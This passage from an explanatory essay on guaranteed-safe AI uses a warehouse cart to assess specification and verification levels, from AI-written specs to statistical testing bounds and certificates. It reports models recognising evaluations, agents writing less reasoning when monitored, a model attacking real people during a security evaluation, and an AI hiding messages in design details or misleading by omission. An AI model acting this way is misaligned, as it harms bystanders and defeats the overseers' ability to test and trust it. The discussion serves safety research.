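At S4, the top level of the specification is still logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of some of the words. To let the cart push through curtains but not into people, the engineers could write:

P≥0.99999 [ □[0,8h] ¬(moving ∧ person) ]

Here ∧ means "and". "Moving" is true while the wheels are turning, and "person" is the output of a neural network that takes a scan of whatever is touching the cart and returns true or false. The paper calls such components "uninterpreted" because nobody knows what the network has learned to treat as a person.

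The proof now covers only what the network classifies as a person. If the network fails to recognise a worker crouching in a dark jacket, a cart can hit the worker and still meet the specification. The world model also has to predict shapes, clothing and lighting, because the network needs a scan, whereas the S3 rule needed only the distance to the walking area. Such a world model would probably have to be a learned simulator, which means a lower W level.

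Optimisation makes the network's errors more dangerous. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the network often fails to detect people in one dim aisle, the cart rarely brakes there, so that aisle is the fastest route. A planner that looks for the fastest route the specification allows will send the cart down that aisle, although nobody intended this.

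Whether S4 is safer than S3 depends on where the people are. Suppose someone steps onto the cart's side of the floor once every 100 days, and a cart allowed into the walking area would meet 200 people there a day. The network fails to detect one person in 1,000, and a cart that doesn't brake hits one in ten of the people it meets. The table leaves out the one shift in 100,000 in which each rule allows a failure.

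| Rules in force | People hit on the cart's side, per million days | People hit in the walking area, per million days |
|---|---|---|
| Area rule (S3) | 1,000 | 0 |
| Person rule (S4) | 1 | 20,000 |
| Both (S4) | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, replacing the area rule with the person rule would make the warehouse about twenty times more dangerous. Using both rules would be far safer than using either alone, even if the tolerated failures added another 20 people. If the cart met fewer than ten people a day in the walking area, the person rule alone would be safer than the area rule alone. Readers can't tell from the S level which arrangement is safer, because the safest and the most dangerous arrangements in the table are both S4.

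### S5: specifications written by AI

At S5, an AI writes the specification in parts, and people audit every part. For the cart, one part might define a person as any object between 40 centimetres and 2.2 metres tall that has moved by itself in the past minute. The warehouse's safety officer can read this definition and notice that it leaves out somebody who has fainted. The officer could not find such an omission by reading a network's weights. The parts can still fail in combination, for example if one measures distance from the cart's centre and another from its bumper.

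How well this would work depends on how often the AI gets the meaning right and how often auditors notice when it doesn't. Most of the evidence comes from software and mathematics. A program's specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs. A verifier may approve a faulty program if the specification accepts wrong outputs, or reject a good one if the specification rules out correct outputs.

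*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification without either fault for 52.3% of them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. A specification counted as correct only if it handled every hidden test case, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, two other leading models on 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open models on 21.5% to 25.5%.

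Being able to do a task doesn't guarantee being able to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified incorrectly and found that it could write a correct program for 153 of them.

Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An older model, GPT-5.2, judged 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's to be faithful, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that had compiled. Two other AI models reviewed those 54 and found real translation errors in only four, so 83% is probably too low. But nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

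Results for temporal logic, which the cart's rules use, are worse but come from weaker models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 15.4%. In *ReasonSTL* (2026), training raised accuracy on English instructions from 7% to 42%, though the automatic scoring may have marked some correct formulas as wrong.

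Proof checkers don't catch these errors. As *SemantEq* (2026) points out, Lean checks the proof of a formal statement but not whether the statement matches the informal one. According to one of the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues used, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI agent's translation looked right, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translated statement without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so an audit by the first reviewer alone would have missed the error.

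*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 7,081 programs that a verifier had accepted as meeting specifications written by mostly older models. Only 42.3% of the specifications passed three further checks of their meaning. Some of the others may be fine, because one of the checks flags a specification whenever an attempted proof fails. But 23.6% gave the wrong answer on at least one test case. One of these, for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so a program could have met the specification by returning a list that wasn't there.

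An AI may also copy the behaviour it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with a description of what the program should do, without mentioning the faults. The models wrote a specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. Between 4% and 9% of the programs, depending on the model, passed verification despite their faults, more often because the specification had copied the fault than because it was too weak. These results probably understate what current models can do, because the models ran without extended reasoning and the classification was inconclusive for a third of the programs with the strongest model, GPT-5.5. Similarly, an AI that works out a safe distance for the cart by studying how it drives may define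 it as whatever distance the cart keeps now, even if that is too close.

These failures don't show that people would write better specifications, though the scale seems to assume so by putting hand-written rules at S6. The *VerusEval* team also reviewed 61 of the 762 reference specifications it used as its standard of correctness, and found likely defects in 36. It had picked those 61 because they looked suspicious, so the overall rate is probably much lower. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, compared models with experts on 164 problems. The best model's specifications passed for 28% of the problems, but the experts' specifications passed the tests of correct behaviour for only 30%. The main obstacle was that the AI prover often couldn't prove that a specification gave the right answer, even when it did.

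AI can help with the audit, but it misses errors too. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 incorrect ones. *SCP-NL2TL* translates each formula back into English and has a language model compare the result with the original instruction. This would catch many mistakes, but probably not the one in the alarm rule, because the instruction and the translation would both contain the word "until".

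Imperfect specifications can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. But all these studies used tasks whose intended meaning was already fairly precise. There are no hidden test cases for "person" or "safe distance", so S5 for a warehouse would rely much more on the auditors.

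### S6: a formal definition of harm

At S6, people write formal rules by hand for comprehensive safety properties. One approach is to list everything that could go wrong. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority. The cart's rulebook would cover collisions, falling loads, battery fires and blocked exits. It would also have to specify what the cart should do if the only way to avoid a person on its own side is to swerve into the walking area. Such a list contains only the dangers its writers thought of, so a more general approach is to define harm itself.

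An appendix to the paper sketches such a definition. It starts with a causal model and gives every possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1. It also adds a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event then causes harm if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. If some alternative event had happened instead, the outcome would have had a higher utility.

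(The full definition of causation is somewhat more complicated.)

Suppose a worker steps in front of the cart while it is travelling at one metre per second. The cart brakes but still bruises the worker's shin. Let the worker's utility be 1 if unhurt, 0.8 if bruised and 0.3 with a broken leg. The cart's speed meets the second condition because at half that speed it would have stopped in time. Its braking does not meet the condition, because without braking the cart would have broken the worker's leg.

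Whether the speed caused harm now depends on the default. If workers normally finish a shift unhurt, the default is 1 and the bruise is a harm. If bruises are a normal part of warehouse work, the default might be 0.8, in which case the outcome is no worse than the default and the cart has harmed nobody. On this reading, a warehouse with a more dangerous past has a lower default, so fewer of the injuries its carts cause count as harm.

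The default matters so much because the second condition is easy to meet. The cart could always have stayed parked, which would have prevented almost any injury it was involved in. The default also determines whether failing to help is a harm. If the cart could have called for first aid and didn't, whether that was a harm depends on whether injured workers normally get first aid promptly. Setting the utilities takes judgement too, because if the cart swerves to avoid one worker and bruises another, somebody has to give the whole outcome a single number.

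The paper calls the definition a starting point and says that using it in a complex world model would be challenging. The definition still has an advantage over a learned predicate. A safety inspector who thinks the default of 0.8 is too low can ask the warehouse to change it, but nobody can find the corresponding assumption in a neural network.

### S7: everything people might want

A specification at S7 "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". For the cart, this would cover how much noise it makes, whether a delivery is worth the electricity and whether the warehouse should replace its staff with carts. People disagree about such things and change their minds, so it isn't clear that a complete encoding could exist. The paper recommends the more modest aim of settling acceptable levels of risk by collective deliberation.

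Learning what people want from their behaviour is also difficult because, according to the paper, most kinds of data don't determine a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. For example, a worker who always waits for the cart to pass may be frightened or merely polite, and seeing the worker wait more times won't show which.

### One number for two qualities

The step from S2 to S3 makes a specification more exact but usually narrower, and the step from S3 to S4 does the reverse. S5 also depends on who wrote the specification. Suppose the cart has one rule about the walking area and another about stopping after an alarm. If an engineer writes them, they are S3. If an AI writes the same formulas and an engineer audits them, they fit the definition of S5, which ranks above an S4 rule that protects people everywhere.

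S5 was probably meant for broad specifications, but its definition doesn't require breadth. A list of hazards would be more informative than the level. For a cart with both the area rule and the person rule, the list would show an exact rule against entering the walking area, a learned rule against hitting people elsewhere, and no rule against blocking a fire exit.

### How much coverage is enough?

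In the forum discussion of the paper, a sceptic argued that finding an adequate safety specification would not be much easier than finding one for full value alignment, which would be close to S7. The sceptic used the example of an AI's influence on people's minds. A good specification should let a conversation change someone's ideas radically but not drive them insane, and the sceptic saw no reason to think anyone could write such a rule. Requiring an AI to act cautiously under many candidate specifications might only make it do nothing, or keep the world on whichever path seemed least harmful.

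David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, conceded much of this. He thought it plausible that AI systems of roughly human-level ability or above should not influence people's minds, except through the agreed results of their work, until someone solves value alignment. That would rule out general-purpose chatbots at that level. He also agreed that the approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing. But he argued that AI could transform the economy by doing narrow tasks that people can write specifications for. His example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script.

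The sceptic replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly. Dalrymple had himself suggested that it might hide messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, and he expected that penalising unnecessary complexity would reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The sceptic pointed out that a system can also mislead by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and thought that such a penalty would not amount to a guarantee.

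Dalrymple's answer works for the solar-panel robots, because their specification can fall far short of S7 and still cover most of the ways they could hurt anyone. The answer is weaker for an AI that designs the robots, because engineers will read its designs and act on them. A specification for that AI has to cover what the designs might lead people to do.

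## What can testing and sampling establish?

Now that the cart has a world model and a rule, the simplest way to check whether its driving software follows the rule is to run the software many times and watch for failures. Levels V0 to V7 of the verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* are mostly versions of this method, and differ in how testers choose what to run.

| Level | What the testers do | What a clean result shows | What could still be wrong |
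|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | Nothing that yields a number | Nothing | Anything |
| V1 | An engineer steps in front of the cart in whatever ways come to mind | The cart has no failure obvious enough for that engineer to find | Anything the engineer didn't think of |
| V2 | They put every cart through the same list of scenarios | The cart passes the list, and buyers can compare it with other carts | Situations that aren't on the list |
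| V3 | A program fills in a template at random, such as "a person enters aisle A at speed S in lighting L" | Failures are rare among the situations the template produces | Situations the template can't describe, and very rare combinations |
| V4 | A tool puts a simulated person in the cart's way, notes how close the cart came, and tries to make the next case worse | This tool found no failure in the time it had | Failures with no near misses to lead the tool to them |
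| V5 | The same, but the tool also looks at the software's internal states and tries to trigger the parts that earlier tests left idle | The tool found no failure in the parts it managed to trigger | Failures that need an unusual combination of parts |
| V6 | A sampler draws scenarios in a way that would reach every possible input if it ran forever | The sampler's estimate of the risk would eventually be right | The estimate may be far off now |
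| V7 | The same, but the search begins where trouble seems most likely | The suspicious places it has searched look clean | Failures in places nobody suspected |

Testers can run the software in the real warehouse or in the world model. Errors in the world model can't affect real runs, but real runs are slow and some are dangerous. Simulated runs are fast and safe, but their results hold only in the model. Each simulation also needs a definite probability to draw from. If the model allows the cart's chance of moving away to be anything from 0.75 to 0.85, a tester who simulates it at 0.8 will learn nothing about the much higher risk at 0.75. The cart is simple enough that the tester knows 0.75 is the worst case, but in a complicated model the tester would have to search for the worst case.

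### Looking for trouble

V4 and V5 are forms of fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly feeds inputs to a program and uses the responses to choose new ones. V4 is black-box fuzzing, where the tool has access only to the program's behaviour, while V5 is white-box fuzzing, where it also has access to the program's internal workings.

The difference between black-box and white-box tools is clearest with ordinary code. Suppose a line left over from development switches off the brakes whenever the distance sensor returns 4,294,967,295, one of about 4.3 billion possible readings. A black-box tool would find the fault only by sending exactly that number, and would need about three billion random guesses for an even chance of doing so. Testing nearby readings wouldn't help, because even 4,294,967,294 has no effect on the brakes. A white-box tool can detect a branch that its tests haven't entered, work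 out which reading leads there, and try it.

A neural network has no such branches to read. The tool can instead try to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, but the network's behaviour depends on how neurons combine, so activating each one once falls far short of testing everything the network can do.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that each run fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is about 5%, so anyone who sees 3,000 clean runs has fairly good evidence that *p* is lower than that. In general:

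95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, the tester had at most a 5% chance of seeing the clean record that led to the claim. It doesn't mean that the cart has a 95% chance of being safe. That chance would also depend on how likely the cart was to be safe before anyone tested it.

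The paper uses the example of a car that drives a million miles without an accident. This gives only about 63% confidence that its accident rate is below one per million miles, because a car with a rate of exactly one per million miles would still drive that far without an accident 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the car needs to drive about three million miles without an accident.

The warehouse tolerates one bad shift in 100,000, so it needs 300,000 clean shifts. One cart working one shift a day would take more than 800 years, and a hundred carts would take about eight. Even a cart whose true risk is one in a million per shift has about a one in four chance of entering the walking area at least once in 300,000 shifts. After one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the warehouse needs about 474,000 shifts in total.

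After a year without failures, the 95% bound multiplied by *n* still allows an average of three failures in the next year, so a clean record is weak evidence.

### Does V2 really give no guarantee?

According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at V8 or above. But a standard set of tests can bound the cart's failure rate if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations it will meet. Suppose a safety institute draws 3,000 scenarios at random from last year's warehouse logs and the cart passes them all. This gives a modest guarantee that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 per scenario, with 95% confidence, provided that next year resembles last year.

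The definition of V2 doesn't require random sampling. If an expert picks the 3,000 scenarios by hand, they may be much harder or much easier than normal work, and passing them all doesn't bound the failure rate. Nor does passing them if the developers have seen the scenarios and adjusted the software to pass. V3 has a similar problem. Passing a million random scenarios from a template supports a bound of three failures in a million for scenarios from that template, but real people may do things the template doesn't include.

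V4 and V5 don't provide a bound on the failure rate. A fuzzer chooses each test based on the previous ones, so its runs are neither independent nor typical, and a million clean runs don't show that the failure rate is below three in a million. Fuzzing is still the better way to find failures, which is what developers want while they can still repair the software. Since a clean V4 result may not support a bound even when a clean V2 result does, the order from V2 to V5 makes more sense as a ranking of how well each method finds failures than as a ranking of guarantees.

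A sensible team would fuzz the software until the tool stops finding failures, then run a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate. If the sample reveals a failure and the team retrains the network to fix it, the team has to start a new sample, because the earlier runs tested different software.

### Very low failure rates

Software engineers worked out the limits of this kind of testing when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would have to run a single copy for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before they could expect to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems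 are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

The one-in-a-billion requirement is defensible. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a similar figure for critical aircraft systems, one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single critical system on each aircraft, and each aircraft has many.

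Even if testers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the required reliability can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

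Testing takes so long because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it had risen only to 1,054. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini also note that most models used to make such estimates assume that every repair works, although a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

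Another shortcut is to build two systems separately and let either of them stop the cart. Three thousand failure-free runs of each would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the systems fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate below one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, since it would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Two neural networks trained on the same camera footage would be especially unlikely to fail independently, because both might overlook the same worker crouching in a dark jacket.

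Systems that handle few inputs in normal use but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day in normal use, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the one-in-a-billion system falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The exception may not cover an AI that approves one engineering design a day, because testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which may take weeks.

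These results still hold because they follow from arithmetic, not from the state of software in 1993. They apply to black-box testing and to extrapolation from past failures. They don't rule out establishing a very low failure rate by reasoning about how the software works.

### When the system recognises a test

A bound from random testing also depends on the test runs being like the runs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini say that the test cases must be statistically representative, and that nobody could yet use results from one environment to predict the software's reliability in another. For example, if the warehouse staff sweep the floor whenever an inspector visits, the cart's record on inspection days is poor evidence about other days.

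Tests of advanced AI models may not show how the models behave elsewhere, because the models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

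If a model recognises 96% of tests, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and never mistakes real use for a test, only the other 4% of tests are informative. A record of 300,000 clean tests then provides no more evidence than 12,000 clean tests that the model did not recognise, and the bound on the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean tests would establish anything about real use.

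That is a worst case, and the 96% figure doesn't show that it has happened, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or conclude that it is without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or even of whether it made them better or worse, and nobody can correct the bound without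 such an estimate.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are watched. 凤凰网 reports an OpenAI finding that AI agents write down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Testers also can't rely on a model to say that it suspects a test. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Noticing a test is presumably easier than solving such problems, so a model could probably do it without writing anything down.

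Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, which is a reason not to dismiss the attacks as playing along with a supposed game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, and it means that a failed test keeps most of its value as evidence even if awareness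 makes a passed test much less informative.

Test recognition would do no harm if the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, a property that cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. To show that a model has this property, researchers need to observe how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and their tests will provide few such cases if it is suspicious 96% of the time. They could instead count failures in real use, which would give them a representative sample, but those failures would be real accidents.

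### V6 and V7: covering everything eventually

In principle, a V6 verifier solves the problem of models recognising tests, because it would cover every possible input if it ran forever. A model can recognise a test only if something in its inputs differs from real use, so a verifier that tries every input will also try the ones that the model treats as real use.

V6 gives only an asymptotic guarantee, which means that the estimate becomes correct in the limit of unlimited computation, with no bound on its error at any earlier time. The cart's camera can produce too many different images to check them all. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels, far fewer than the camera has, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

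Such an estimate can be wrong if the sampler rarely reaches the scenarios in which the cart fails. Suppose that power cuts take up 0.1% of the time in the world model, and that the cart always hits someone during a power cut and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is one in 1,000. Drawing scenarios independently is often impractical in a complicated model, so many samplers start from one scenario and repeatedly change it slightly, using rules that make each kind of scenario appear as often in the long run as it does in the model. To get from a normal day to a power cut by small changes, the sampler must pass through some very unlikely scenarios, such as one with half the lamps dead. Suppose that it reaches a power cut once in ten million steps on average and then stays among the power cuts for about 10,000 steps.

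After a million steps, there is a 90% chance that the sampler has produced no scenario with a power cut and still estimates the risk as zero. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper bound of three in a million, more than 300 times below the true risk of 0.1%. The rule fails because it requires independent runs, and each of these scenarios is nearly a copy of the one before. Nothing in the record of those million steps would reveal the mistake. If the sampler then reaches the power-cut scenarios and stays there for 10,000 steps, its estimate jumps to about 1%, which is ten times too high. The estimate will settle close to the true value only after billions of steps.

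*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that nobody can trust a particular estimate of this kind, because the sampler may have missed a whole region, but argues that the estimate's trustworthiness always increases with computation. That is true on average, but an individual estimate can get worse before it gets better, as in the jump from zero to 1%.

The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does allow for verifiers that never finish, but the condition that it places on them appears to contain a slip. A footnote requires that

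V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′

where π is the policy, m is the world model, t and t′ are running times, and V is the set of values that the verifier returns for the safety score. As printed, every set is contained in the later ones, so running the verifier for longer could only make its answer vaguer. The same footnote describes the estimates as "increasingly accurate", so the inclusion should presumably point the other way.

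The direction in which the sets change matters for V6. If they can only shrink, and they converge on the true value, every earlier set must also have contained that value, so the verifier was sound all along. The power-cut sampler doesn't meet this condition if it reports its running estimate, because its early estimate of zero risk doesn't contain its later estimate of 1%. To meet it, the sampler would have to return the whole range from 0 to 1 for those first million steps.

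V7 combines eventual coverage with white-box fuzzing. The paper also describes V6 as similar to V5, which is white-box fuzzing, so the definitions of V6 and V7 nearly coincide. V7 seems to add a search that begins where failures are most likely. If the engineers are worried about bad lighting, and the world model lets them set the lights directly, they can have the sampler draw power cuts half the time instead of 0.1% of the time, and it will find the failure almost at once. To convert the result into a risk, they must weight each of these failures by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have a power cut and fail, and 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 gives the correct 0.1%.

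The tool can also find suspicious places by itself. For a neural network that detects people, it can calculate which small change to the camera picture would most reduce the network's confidence that the picture shows a person, make that change and repeat. The paper calls this adversarial gradient optimisation.

This makes V7 much better than V6 at finding failures that somebody suspects or that a gradient leads to. But the cart might also fail when it meets a person carrying a large mirror, which nobody has thought to test. The sampler will eventually try a case with a mirror, but perhaps later than an undirected sampler would, because it spends half its time testing in the dark. Until then its estimate leaves out this failure, and the engineers can't tell how much else it leaves out without a formula for how much of the space the search has covered, which V8 requires.

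## What do finite bounds and proofs add?

At V8, the verifier comes with a formula for how much it has left to check. At V9, it comes with an upper bound that the risk never exceeds, and at V10 it comes with a proof that people can read.

### V8: a known error after finite work

The simplest way to reach V8 is to draw scenarios from the world model at random, each independently of the others, and apply Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the cart fails in a share *f* of *n* simulated shifts, while its true failure rate in the model is *p*. Then for any margin *m*:

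chance that *p* ≥ *f* + *m* is at most e^(−2*nm*²)

If engineers want a margin of 0.01 and accept a one-in-a-million chance that a lucky sample misleads them, they need ln(1,000,000) / (2 × 0.01²) shifts, or about 69,000. If the cart fails in 138 of them, or 0.2%, they can report that the true rate is below 1.2%. The power-cut sampler couldn't use this formula because its scenarios weren't independent.

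Reducing the chance of a misleading sample from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of shifts needed, but a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. Even at one in a million, a margin of one in 100,000, the warehouse's limit, would need about 69 billion shifts. If the cart never fails during those shifts, the rule for clean records needs only about 1.4 million for the same confidence.

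The number of shifts doesn't depend on how complicated the scenarios are, which is a great advantage over covering the scenarios with a grid. Suppose six numbers describe a scenario: two for the cart's position, two for a person's position, and two for their speeds. With 100 values for each number, the grid has 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. A computer that simulates 10,000 scenarios a second would finish the random sample in seven seconds and the grid in about three years. Adding a seventh number for the brightness of the lamps would increase the grid's time to more than 300 years and leave the sample's time unchanged.

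A finished grid can rule out every failure, though. Suppose the cart clears the person by at least 30 centimetres at the centre of every cell, and the engineers can prove that the clearance varies by at most 10 centimetres within a cell. Then the cart doesn't hit the person in any of the scenarios. The random sample can't establish this, because it can miss rare collisions. If one scenario in 100,000 ends in a collision, there is an even chance that 69,000 random scenarios include none.

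An unfinished grid is harder to interpret because the cart may spend most of its time in the untested cells. Engineers who have tested 90% of the cells know how much of the space they have covered, as V8 requires, but not how likely the cart is to enter the other 10%. They should weight each cell by its probability in the world model. If every tested cell is safe and the untested ones have a total probability of 3%, the risk is at most 3%, and an unlucky sample can't make this bound wrong. This is already a V9 bound, so the definition of V8 covers some results that belong in V9.

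### V9: a bound that is never too low

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bookkeeping to language models, which write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the cart uses a language model to decide what to do when somebody is near the line, and an answer is acceptable if it keeps the cart still. The model answers "Stop" with probability 0.7, "Wait" with 0.2 and "Go" with 0.06, and starts a longer answer with the remaining 0.04. The chance of an acceptable answer is then at least 0.9 and at most 0.94. The program then extends the most probable unfinished answer by one token, updates the bounds and repeats. The user can stop at any time, because the true probability always lies between the bounds and they only move closer together.

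Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for insecure code, toxic language and leaks of private data. With the same budget, their program proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a sampling method did. Proving a prompt safe is harder. To show that the chance of a bad answer is below one in 100,000, the program has to account for all but one in 100,000 of the probability, which is spread over an enormous number of possible answers when answers are long.

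Each of these bounds also covers only one prompt. To assess many prompts, the team drew a random sample from a collection of adversarial prompts and computed a bound for each one. From these V9 bounds, they reached the V8 conclusion, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model on every task.

Adding up cases doesn't work for the cart, which can run forever. A V9 verifier then needs an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once. For the cart, such an argument can use the function B(x) = (1/4)ˣ, where x is the number of cells between the cart and the walking area. It has three useful properties:

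1. In the walking area x is 0, so B is 1.
2. Everywhere else B is positive.
3. When the cart takes a step, B stays the same on average. The cart moves away with probability 0.8, which divides B by 4, or nearer with probability 0.2, which multiplies B by 4. The average is 0.8 × B/4 + 0.2 × 4B = 0.2B + 0.8B = B.

If ten million carts all start ten cells away, each starts with B = (1/4)¹⁰, and their values add up to about 9.5. Each cart stops for good if it enters the area. Because of the third property, the expected total is still about 9.5 however long the carts run. A cart in the area contributes 1 to the total and no cart contributes less than zero, so on average at most about 9.5 carts can have entered. The risk for each cart is therefore at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about 9.5 in ten million, whether the cart runs for an hour or forever.

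The direct calculation gave the same number, but it relied on the cart being very simple. The argument from B also works when B falls on average, so engineers can use it without knowing the exact risk. A function like this is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. Checking a candidate for the cart takes one line of algebra:

| Candidate | Average after one step | Bound on the risk from ten cells away |
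|---|---|---|
| (1/2)ˣ | 0.8 times its old value | About one in 1,000 |
| (1/4)ˣ | Unchanged | About one in a million |
| (1/5)ˣ | 1.16 times its old value | None, because the average rises |

Finding a good candidate is the hard part. The first one in the table is valid but far too weak for the warehouse, and the last is slightly too strong, so it proves nothing. Here the engineers only have to find one number, but a certificate for a real cart would be a function of its position, its speed, the dust and the people nearby. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual method for complicated systems, which is to train a neural network as the certificate, search for states where it breaks one of the conditions, and retrain it on those states.

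*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a theorem of the same kind for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. If a suitable certificate is at least β in the unsafe region, the system has a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching its goal without entering that region. Dividing the cart's B by its starting value puts B in roughly this form, so that it starts at 1 and reaches 4¹⁰, about a million, in the walking area.

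V9 also includes proofs that the probability of failure in the model is zero, such as the earlier argument that a cart that brakes whenever a person comes within two metres will stop before touching anyone. Both kinds of proof cover every state in the model, so the driving software can't pass by recognising a test.

However, the definition does not limit how large the bound can be. A sound bound of 40% is V9 and ranks above a V8 estimate of 1.2%, although the V8 estimate would be more useful to the warehouse. A V9 claim is therefore of little use unless it includes the bound.

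### Verifying neural networks

The cart's certificate relied on knowing how the cart moves. If a neural network drives the cart, the cart's movements depend on the network's output in every state, so certifying the cart requires proving facts about the network. If the certificate is itself a network, checking it also requires such proofs and takes much more than a line of algebra.

Most tools start with a range of possible inputs and calculate the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how this loses precision. A network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. It computes *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, then adds the two results. The output is 2*a*, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that tracks only ranges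 calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each intermediate result and adds them to get −4 to 4 for the output, which is sound but too wide. If the specification requires an output of at most 3, the tool can't determine whether the network meets it.

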